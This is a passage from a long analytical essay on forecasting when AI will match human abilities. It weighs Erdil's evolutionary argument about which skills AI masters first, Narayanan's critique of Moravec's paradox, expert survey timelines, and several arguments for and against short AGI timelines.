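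Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill, so Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best performers after equal training. Selection tends to remove large differences in valuable traits. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another, but we wouldn't expect people's metabolic efficiency to vary that much. In a March 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, Erdil estimated that chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computation to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, which suggests to him that evolution never optimised them for chess.

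Readers of a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum debated the claim that people differ little at old skills. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could match with any amount of training. Another replied that these sports are not old skills, and that walking and running fit the pattern better. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in nine, only 4.5 times as long. By contrast, an ordinary chess player would still lose to a grandmaster if given 4.5 times as much thinking time.

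This exchange shows how much the size of a gap depends on the unit. Erdil's club player and champion are 1,600 Elo points apart, so the odds against the club player are about 10,000 to one. The walker's chance of winning the marathon is no better, yet the gap in running looks small when measured in hours, while the gap in chess looks enormous when measured in computation. Ranking tasks by this method would require one unit that suits all of them, and there is no obvious candidate.

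Sutskever agreed that evolution has probably helped people a great deal with vision and movement. But he argued that people also learn mathematics and programming reliably from few examples, although neither existed for most of human history, and he took this as evidence that people have a better general method of learning than AI. If so, the brain's advantage extends to new skills as well as old ones, and AI has caught up at programming by practising far more than any person could.

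This is a serious problem for applying Erdil's argument to general reasoning. He expects plentiful data to make up for poor algorithms, but on unfamiliar problems data can do that only if practice on other problems carries over.

### The predicted order

Erdil combined evolutionary history with the availability of data to predict which kinds of work AI would take over first.

| Work | Evolutionary history | Training data | Prediction |
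|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Recent | Abundant | Early |
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Recent | Scarce, but developers can pay for it or generate it | Early |
| Novels, music and digital art | No older than language | Abundant | Early |
| Senior management | Recent | Very scarce | Large parts early, with people keeping the posts |
| Plumbing, surgery and car repair | Relies on old skills of perception and movement | Costly to collect in the real world | Late |

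In-person work alone doesn't put a job late on this list. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but Erdil thinks their work requires little complex perception or dexterity.

In the podcast, he also put agency and common sense among the difficult abilities. By agency he meant carrying out plans and adapting them when circumstances change. He described a puzzle in which a model has to find a password in one of sixteen numbered files, and each command costs a dollar. The model is told that if it opens an empty file, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if it were in an earlier one, opening a later, empty file would break the rule. Reasoning models of the time opened files at random until they found it.

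Erdil used this puzzle to show how AI can be good at mathematics and still lack common sense. But the puzzle is also a very easy test of reasoning. It is hard to say that reasoning evolved recently and is therefore easy for machines if the same ability is treated as old and difficult whenever the problem has an ordinary setting.

### Forecasts that extended the abilities of their day

In March 2025, Erdil explained why he preferred this kind of argument to extending past progress. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson had asked AI experts how much of the way to human-level ability their field had covered in twenty years. Their answers implied that the rest would take a century or more. Ray Kurzweil had instead started from the brain, which he estimated in 1999 performs about 10^16 operations a second, and used the falling cost of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029. Erdil accepts that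 extending trends often works better for tasks that AI can already do passably, but he objects to using it for tasks that AI can't do at all.

He thinks economists in particular tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of present AI. One example was Frey and Osborne's assumption that programmers would have to write the rules. They also expected computers to do best where success is easy to measure. Erdil says clear goals still matter, but for a different reason: they let developers train a model by rewarding it for success. Language models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so this part of Frey and Osborne's forecast has held up quite well.

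Another example is the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do at the time. In the accompanying article (Harvard Business School Publishing, 2016), Ng wrote that almost all of AI's recent progress consisted of using an input, A, to quickly produce a simple response, B. Erdil points out that the table did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025.

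Ng was describing the present, so the omissions were not failed predictions. His description even covers language models, which take some text as A, produce the next word as B, and write an essay by repeating this. A forecaster in 2016 could have known exactly what kind of thing these systems did and still had no idea how much they could achieve by doing it.

Erdil's most recent target was Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs it, the estimate starts from the finding that language models could affect about 20% of US work, measured by wages. Only 23% of that is worth automating, a share taken from a study of computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of work. AI saves 30%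 of labour costs on those tasks, and labour is half of their total cost, so the saving is 15%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

Erdil describes Acemoglu's 0.7% as the effect on economic output, but according to MIT Sloan it is the effect on productivity, and Acemoglu's estimates for GDP are about 1.1%, or 1.8% at most. These are still small numbers, so the error does little to weaken Erdil's argument that within ten years AI will do many tasks it couldn't do at all in 2024. If AI could affect 60% of work and half of that were worth automating, the calculation that gave 0.7% would give 4.5%.

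Acemoglu had considered new tasks, but he expected smaller gains from them. In his view, AI had started with work whose results are easy to measure and would later face harder problems, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. His disagreement with Erdil is therefore partly about what makes a task difficult. Acemoglu expects tasks without a clear measure of success to be hard, while Erdil pays more attention to how long a skill has been evolving.

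### Searching for algorithms as good as the brain's

Erdil also used the brain to estimate a probability. He argued that developers could build a network that does any mental task a person can do if they had:

- 10^15 FLOP per second to run it;
- 10^24 FLOP to train it;
- as much data as a person encounters while growing up;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

By 2025, developers had everything except the algorithm for most tasks. The size of the genome suggests that the algorithm would take up much less than 100 megabytes. Erdil used physical limits on the useful computation that could have happened during evolution to estimate that finding the algorithm would take at most 10^45 FLOP. This is 10,000 times the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor, which counted only the activity of nervous systems.

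He estimated that AI developers had already used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total. With nothing to indicate where between that amount and 10^45 the answer lies, he spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in computation is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The chance of success is then the number of tenfold increases that developers will make divided by the number in the whole range:

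chance = log₁₀(growth) ÷ (log₁₀(upper bound) − log₁₀(computation so far))

Erdil expected total computation to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which is three tenfold increases. The chance of human-level AI by then is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, if developers had used 10^30 FLOP, and 3 ÷ 19, or about 16%, if they had used only 10^26. Erdil estimated around 20%, then halved it to 10% in case the whole model was wrong.

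The table shows how the result depends on the upper bound, before any halving.

| Upper bound (FLOP) | Chance by 2030 if 10^26 used so far | Chance by 2030 if 10^30 used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 33% | 60% |
| 10^41 | 20% | 27% |
| 10^45 | 16% | 20% |
| 10^50 | 13% | 15% |
| 10^60 | 9% | 10% |

Raising Erdil's bound by a factor of a quadrillion only cuts his estimate by about half. The assumption that the probability is spread evenly matters more. Suppose a forecaster who starts from 10^30 thinks we probably need a search nearly as large as evolution's, and puts 90% of the probability between 10^40 and 10^45. That leaves 10% for the ten tenfold increases from 10^30 to 10^40, so the chance by 2030 falls to 3%.

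An even spread with a firm upper bound also makes success more likely after each failure. If developers reach 10^33 FLOP without success, only twelve tenfold increases remain, and the chance that the next three will be enough rises from 20% to 25%. This happens because Erdil's model guarantees success by 10^45 FLOP, and each failure rules out some of the possible requirements below that limit. In Davidson's model, failure instead lowers the chance of success in the next trial.

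It is also doubtful that all the computation used so far counts as a search for better algorithms, since much of it went into training large models with existing methods. On the other hand, researchers can think about what to try next, which evolution could not. Erdil also notes that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. He expected the first human-level systems to do this, and thought it should raise the probability significantly above 10%. In the Epoch AI podcast three weeks later, he put the probability at about 15%.

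Despite these figures, Erdil said in the same podcast that he expected AI able to do any remote job to be about 30 years away, because he did not expect computation to keep growing so fast. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at a company to automate work, told Patel that AI had gained a major new ability about once for every thousandfold increase in computation. Besiroglu listed games, language, and then abstract reasoning and programming. He thought there might be room for only three or four more tenfold increases before data centres and power plants used a sizeable share of the world's output. On that pattern, AI would gain about one more major ability before growth slowed, and Erdil suspected that it still lacked more than one.

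The calculation covers human-level AI as a whole and gives no separate probability for general reasoning. To estimate one, a forecaster has to combine the calculation with the evolutionary argument about which abilities come first.

### Narayanan's doubts about the paradox

In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center, argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has properly tested the paradox. A proper test would require a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers instead argue from the tasks that interest them.

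They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. They pay more attention to football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and to searching the web, which machines do better.

To see how this could create the paradox, imagine 100 tasks divided equally among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks are easy for machines whether they are easy or hard for people, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. Suppose researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only five from each of the other two groups. Of the 30 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 25 are hard for machines. A forecaster who looked only at these would conclude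 that 83% of what people find easy is hard for machines.

Some readers of AI as Normal Technology, the site that published the essay, disagreed with some of its examples. One objected that the essay called tasks "hard" whether they took long practice, took a lot of work or were merely unpleasant. Learning to play football well takes years, while searching the web is easy for anyone who can read but would take a person a very long time.

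The selection effect is a strong argument against the popular version of the paradox. It is a weaker argument against Erdil's theory, because he never claimed that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He thinks the two kinds of difficulty would be correlated if natural selection hadn't favoured some skills so heavily. A comment on *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* describes how the two could agree within one ability but differ between abilities. Both people and machines find it harder to recognise a half-hidden cat than one in plain view, and harder to keep track of thirty symbols than three. But a computer may easily do the symbolic tasks that people find hardest and still fail at the easiest visual ones. Erdil's examples are also a selection, and testing his theory would require a fair sample of skills, ranked by how old they are and how strongly evolution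 favoured them.

Narayanan also denies that the paradox can predict which problems AI will solve next. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until the breakthrough of 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*, but they had not yet thought of using graphics processors. Narayanan considers it false comfort to assume that robotics will improve slowly, because a similar breakthrough could happen at any time.

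Vision is also an awkward case for Erdil's theory. It is among our oldest and most heavily selected skills, yet machines matched people at labelling photographs years before they could hold a conversation. Erdil could answer that ImageNet supplied an unusually large amount of labelled data, and that naming objects is only a small part of seeing. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful, because a forecaster in 2010 would have had to know that data would matter more than evolutionary age.

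Narayanan finds the evolutionary explanation highly dubious. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains, where the rules are fixed and complete. Reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox itself. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. He thinks the real limits may have nothing to do with biology. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn immediately who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on which are good. It also can't make up for gaps in medical knowledge by reasoning.

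One reader argued instead that physical tasks are hard for machines because the physical world contains so much more information than a game does. Four bits can record what is on one square of a chessboard, so the whole board fits into 32 bytes, but no amount of storage we could realistically build could hold a full description of a flower. On this account, evolution explains only why we fail to notice this.

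### The predicted order and the evidence of 2026

Progress in software and mathematics has matched Erdil's expectations, judging by METR's time horizons and the FrontierMath results. But language models were already improving quickly at both when he wrote, so this part of his prediction was fairly safe. It also doesn't distinguish his theory from Narayanan's, because programs and proofs are recent human inventions and computers can check them. Erdil predicted the pace less accurately. He said on the Epoch AI podcast that in late 2023 he had expected AI to take perhaps twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

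The two theories differ more about research. Deciding which question to pursue is as recent in evolutionary terms as proving a theorem, but much harder to check. In the small trial by Kirgis and colleagues, agents managed the engineering but did not produce a paper that the original researchers would accept, which favours Narayanan's theory. Erdil had predicted early success only for the abstract parts of research, and he told Patel that automating the whole process would be harder than people think. His theory therefore also fits the trial, but it would fit almost any mixture of success and failure.

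Agency has improved faster than Erdil expected. In March 2025 he guessed that it would probably not be the next major ability to arrive, noting that Claude had taken about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game despite being trained on countless guides to it. He said he would change his mind considerably if models became competent at games they had no guide to. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to meeting this test, but those games are much smaller and tidier than Pokémon. Still, he had argued that animals already have much of the agency that AI lacks, and by that reasoning an ability so old should have taken AI longer to acquire.

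Robotics is the most important part of Erdil's prediction and the part with the least evidence. He noted in 2025 that the field had no good benchmarks, so forecasters have to rely on expert opinion and what robots do in everyday life. Sutskever said that robots can become dexterous through enormous amounts of practice in simulation, but that training a robot in the real world to learn a new skill as quickly as a person does seemed "very out of reach". In January 2026, Narayanan still listed robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers among the things people were waiting for.

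Self-driving cars are the main exception. Waymo began testing them on public roads more than fifteen years ago, and Narayanan reports that they are now much safer than human drivers. Driving depends heavily on vision, so Erdil's theory implies that it would be automated late. Yet self-driving cars were carrying passengers before any AI system could manage a research project to an expert's satisfaction. However, driving requires far less dexterity than plumbing, since a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake.

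The slow progress of household robots fits Erdil's order, but evolution may not be the reason for it. A robot plumber also needs strong, sensitive, durable and cheap hands, as well as records of how plumbers move, which nobody has collected on anything like the scale of internet text. If better hardware and more practice in simulation soon enabled robots to repair sinks, the skill's long evolutionary history would have been a poor guide to its difficulty.

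## 2016 to 2026: expert surveys and timelines, and what they assume comes last

AI researchers have mostly expected machines to gain abilities in a different order from Erdil's. In a 2016 survey, they expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI to do publishable mathematical research only around 2060. By 2026, OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by a single model, but robots had not yet taken over the laundry.

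### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran that survey and has repeated it three times with people who publish at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which AI Impacts defines as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

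The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each. The sample sizes are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the first three surveys are from *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, and those for the fourth are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

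| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between those two surveys. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024.

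Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called "every task" a very high bar because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. The date is therefore a forecast for whichever task machines master last, and it doesn't show whether respondents think that task is research or plumbing.

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the results from reasoning models. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. AI Impacts believes the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants. If those researchers expect faster progress, as people at AI companies often do, the survey's dates are later than those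 of the field as a whole.

### What came early and what came late

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the 2016 results in "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" (2017). These are some of the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI doing as well as people:

| Ability | Forecast made in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry | About 2022 |
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
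| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |
| Publishable mathematical research | About 2060 |

Respondents expected AI research, their own job, to take longer than any of these. This is close to the hardest-last view, although they also expected surgery to take a long time.

The forecast for essays was too late. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski judged GPT-3's writing in 2020 to be roughly at high-school level and GPT-4's in 2023 at undergraduate level. Those dates are three to six years earlier than the forecast.

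Respondents expected mathematics to take longer. By 2023, they had brought their forecast for publishable theorems forward to 22 years away, or about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If mathematicians find that even a few of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 merit publication in a top journal, the 2023 forecast for theorems was nearly two decades too late.

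Respondents in 2023 also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further). AI agents probably did a larger task than this in the July 2026 trial by Kirgis and colleagues.

Survey respondents were too pessimistic about how soon machines would do work on a computer and too optimistic about laundry. Both errors fit Erdil's order, but they fit Narayanan's explanation just as well, since a computer can't easily check whether laundry has been done properly. The errors also come from only a few items on a long questionnaire.

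Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate and sometimes too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* did worse. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

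People outside the field don't seem to assume that great intellectual achievements come last. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of American workers expect it to be capable of at least 80% of their own current work by then. The two questions set different standards, since a system might make one great discovery and still be unable to do warehouse work. But many people seem to find it easier to imagine AI making such a discovery than doing their jobs. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the discovery and over half expected AI to be able to do most of their own work. They know the technology well, but they also have a stake in its success.

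### Tasks and occupations

In every survey, researchers have put the date when machines can do every occupation at least 56 years after the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, interprets the later date as including the time businesses need to adopt the technology, but the definition requires only that someone could build the machines. Some respondents may still have had adoption in mind, which would account for part of the gap.

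People may also take "task" to mean something bounded, such as translating a page, but hear "occupation" and imagine a surgeon who notices that the scan doesn't match the symptoms, talks to the family and decides not to operate. If so, the gap shows how much time researchers add for coordinating many skills in open-ended work, which Brian thought might be the hardest part of AGI. Someone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date would then be quoting their answer for a long list of narrow abilities.

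The method of combining answers may exaggerate the gap. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year when the average probability reaches 50%. Suppose 52 of 100 respondents are certain that machines will manage every occupation within 40 years, and the other 48 are certain it will take more than 150. The average reaches 50% within 40 years. If four people switch to the second group, the average takes more than 150 years to reach 50%. Real answers are less extreme, but when opinions vary widely, the date is still very sensitive to a few people's answers. The occupation dates have moved much more than the task dates.

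The 2023 answers support this explanation. The two groups' dates for a 10% probability were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The gap grew to 69 years at 50%, so most of it comes from the more distant forecasts, for which respondents had the least evidence.

Tom Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions into a single estimate in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He also found that people had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. The two questions come from the same surveys and are almost logically equivalent, so a forecaster who cites only one should explain why.

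### Current timelines and what each treats as hard

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Its latest timelines are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026 from answers collected in April and May. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

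Because of that condition, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (80% times 50%), so the date with even odds overall is later. The panel itself also judges whether AGI has arrived. In an earlier, similar question, the institute had asked what share of panellists would say that AI progress had been rapid, but it reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. It changed its wording after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

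Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has much earlier dates. In July 2026 it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires one system to do well on four tests: a conversation in which it passes for human, Winograd schemas, a university entrance exam in mathematics, and an old video game. The second requires harder tests, including assembling a detailed model car from written instructions.

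| Forecast | What machines must do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (answers from 2024) | Every task, including physical ones | 2042 |
| AI Impacts (answers from 2024) | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the level of a top professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
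| Metaculus, weaker question | Four specified tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

Definitions explain some of the differences. The Metaculus questions are lists of tests, and machines have usually passed such tests well before they could do the jobs that seem to need the same skills. But definitions can't explain why the institute's experts chose a date eight years later than the AI Impacts respondents gave for tasks, since the experts were asked about office work and the respondents had to include plumbing and surgery as well. The experts seem to consider the whole of a professional's job very hard for machines, much like the respondents who answered the question about occupations.

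The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, expects AI to automate programming and AI research early, and the resulting systems to speed up work on everything else. The researchers surveyed in 2016 put AI research near the end of the list. If it is automated early instead, the abilities that follow could arrive much sooner than their own difficulty would suggest. The project's "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", published in April, estimated that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, if AI could manage 16-hour tasks in spring 2026, it could manage tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028.

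Researchers can believe that AGI needs a major new idea and still expect it soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% said AGI already exists, a further 44% expected it within five years, and 52% said it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The first two groups make up 66% of the sample, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must belong to one of those groups and also believe a breakthrough is required. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

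### Harth on long chains of reasoning

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (early 2025), Rafael Harth divides human thought into a thought generator, which produces ideas, and a thought assessor, which judges whether they are any good. He argues that language models became superhuman generators within a few years but have no dedicated assessor. He thinks most benchmarks fail to reveal this because people, too, can answer most test questions with the first idea that comes to mind.

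Assessments of sequential reasoning depend on the assessor. In Harth's example, the task is to number seven cards in a circle so that four adjacent cards each have two neighbours with the same number, while the other three each have neighbours with different numbers.

I'll number the four adjacent cards 2 to 5. Card 2's neighbours match, so cards 1 and 3 are equal. The same rule for cards 3, 4 and 5 means that cards 1, 3 and 5 are all equal, and so are cards 2, 4 and 6. The first six cards therefore alternate, for example 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Card 7 must differ from both numbers, or one of the remaining cards would have matching neighbours, so it can be 2.

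In April 2023 GPT-4 gave an immediate answer, which was a wrong guess. After an update in June it wrote out a chain of reasoning, usually with a mistake somewhere. By early 2025, o3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were checking their conclusions and starting again when they found an error. Harth accepted that a generator can imitate an assessor in this way. But he guessed that models could manage only about four dependent steps, while AGI would have to surpass what a clever person can work out in ten years. He estimated that AGI was more than ten years away, "maybe 15", which means the late 2030s. He admitted that he had made up the numbers on his scale and that his two-component model needed a longer defence.

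A model that gets 95% of steps right fails at more than half of 15-step chains of reasoning. If it can recognise a correct conclusion and has five independent attempts, it succeeds 95% of the time. For a 100-step chain, five attempts give only about a 3% chance of success, so the model would also need to check its work along the way. If there is no way to tell whether a conclusion is correct, extra attempts don't help.

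Harth makes a similar distinction. He expected models to have more trouble when nobody can easily verify the reasoning, and the most trouble when they have to invent a new concept. His example is dietary fibre, a single idea that lets people discuss many different molecules together. He argues that people are bad at following hundreds of steps, but that a good concept combines many steps into one.

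The best reply to Harth is that imitating an assessor has worked far better than he expected. Since he wrote, models have solved research-level mathematics problems and completed programming tasks that take people a working day or more. He allowed that sequential reasoning might be "a single trick", in which case models could go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two years. That possibility now seems to describe progress in mathematics and programming better than his central forecast does.

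Harth's doubts about unverifiable work have held up better. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, agents succeeded at the engineering, which they could test, but not at the research as a whole. He should shorten his timeline considerably if a model completes months of research without anyone scoring its work along the way, or coins a concept that specialists adopt because it is useful. If models keep improving at proofs and programs for several years but not at open-ended research, he was right that the assessor is a separate problem.

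### The argument from slow learning

The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* expresses much more confidence that AGI is far away, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000 and perhaps below 1 in 10,000. It argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, whereas AI systems acquire a large set of skills slowly and then stop learning.

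The essay's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. The essay generously assumes that a human professional practices 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which adds up to 23 years of play. On those figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did. People also keep learning, and some top players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the same few opponents met it repeatedly and found its weaknesses.

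The essay gives several reasons why developers can't just supply 2,500 times as much experience. Almost no recordings exist of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, and models can't yet learn from video the way they learn from text. Work also changes, so a method that needs enormous amounts of data will always be behind. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the increase in reinforcement learning that language models have already had would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and training rewards its successes.)

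Better algorithms weaken the point about electricity, but perhaps not by enough for 2032. Ord appears to have considered an increase of about a millionfold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for training in general, they would provide a factor of about 2,000 in seven years and a factor of a million in between twelve and thirteen.

A bigger flaw in the comparison with AlphaStar is that AlphaStar began knowing nothing, while a person starts StarCraft with years of experience of objects, maps, goals and opponents. A fairer test is how quickly a trained system learns something new. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the human standard on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This is strong evidence against the claim that current methods can't produce fast learning, though the games are small and Astra doesn't face opponents who study it for months.

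Demski gives another reason to doubt that slow learning is fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up. By making some changes to the design and training repeatedly on the same text, they have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 is far less capable than an adult human, but developers had little reason to make models learn from less data while they still had plenty.

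Another argument in the essay was that, after trillions of words, no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Progress in mathematics has made this argument hard to defend, even if many of the new manuscripts turn out to be wrong.

The essay's probability would be too low even if every objection to scaling were correct. According to the essay, the missing knowledge could arrive soon or take much longer than a century ("Who knows?"). Someone that uncertain can't be 99.9% sure that nobody will find it in seven years. In Davidson's model, even a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, the lowest he favoured, gives a 0.65% chance of AGI in the seven years after 2025. That is more than six times the essay's upper limit, before counting any evidence from recent progress.

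A good test of the essay's main argument would be whether a system can learn StarCraft II, or a new job, from about as much practice as a person needs, and keep up for months as the opponents or the work change. If one did, the argument would no longer apply. If the next few generations of models still needed retraining whenever their work changed, the argument would be much stronger than it looks from the ARC-AGI-3 results, although it still wouldn't justify odds of 1 in 1,000.

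### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on newly solved tasks

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, asked how anyone could be confident that it will arrive soon. Demski put the probability of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%. Benson-Tilsen suspected that such forecasts depend on an induction that people rarely defend, and he asked what justifies it. AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, so people expect it to succeed soon at truly novel ones, although it is currently much worse at them.

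He believes a strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found them through an immense search, and AI researchers have only a few. He especially emphasizes what he calls originary ideas, which a mind works out for itself instead of copying. For example, a child largely forms the concept of a chair alone and attaches the word later. An idea can be originary even if someone else had it first. In his view, a model that learns from human text gets most of its concepts second-hand, so its performance is little evidence of whether it could have formed them itself.

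His objection can be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone gives even odds that general ability is close, and thinks a year of new successes is 95% likely if it is close and 80% likely if it isn't, because developers will keep adding data and training either way. A year of successes then raises their estimate only from 50% to 54%. Success on problems unlike anything in training is much better evidence. If such success is 80% likely when general ability is close and 20% likely otherwise, seeing it raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

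Demski said that models' writing had risen steadily from elementary-school to graduate level, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that stopping there wouldn't be odd at all for systems that learn from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

Demski then argued that developers have already raised that limit twice. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because a model can practise on solutions that no person wrote or judged. He thought further changes might let models draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge, and then infer general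 patterns from the results.

Another participant in the debate objected that Demski was playing whack-a-mole, since he could suggest a remedy for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but others would appear. Demski answered that AI researchers can keep fixing weaknesses for as long as they like, because they can try again when a model fails. He also thought they needn't fix every weakness themselves, because if AI becomes good enough at AI research, it can work on those that remain. Demski shares this assumption about order with the AI Futures Project, and most of his short timeline depends on it.

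Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested how widely AI progress spreads, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. The gains were broad and gradual, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most such tasks by 2030, though only at minimally sufficient quality.

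These results count against the idea that models improve only on the few tasks developers choose for benchmarks. They don't answer Benson-Tilsen's argument, because the study covers common office tasks that language models could plausibly do, and the models were trained on a lot of text about such tasks. By the calculation above, the results are closer to the evidence that raises a 50% estimate to 54%.

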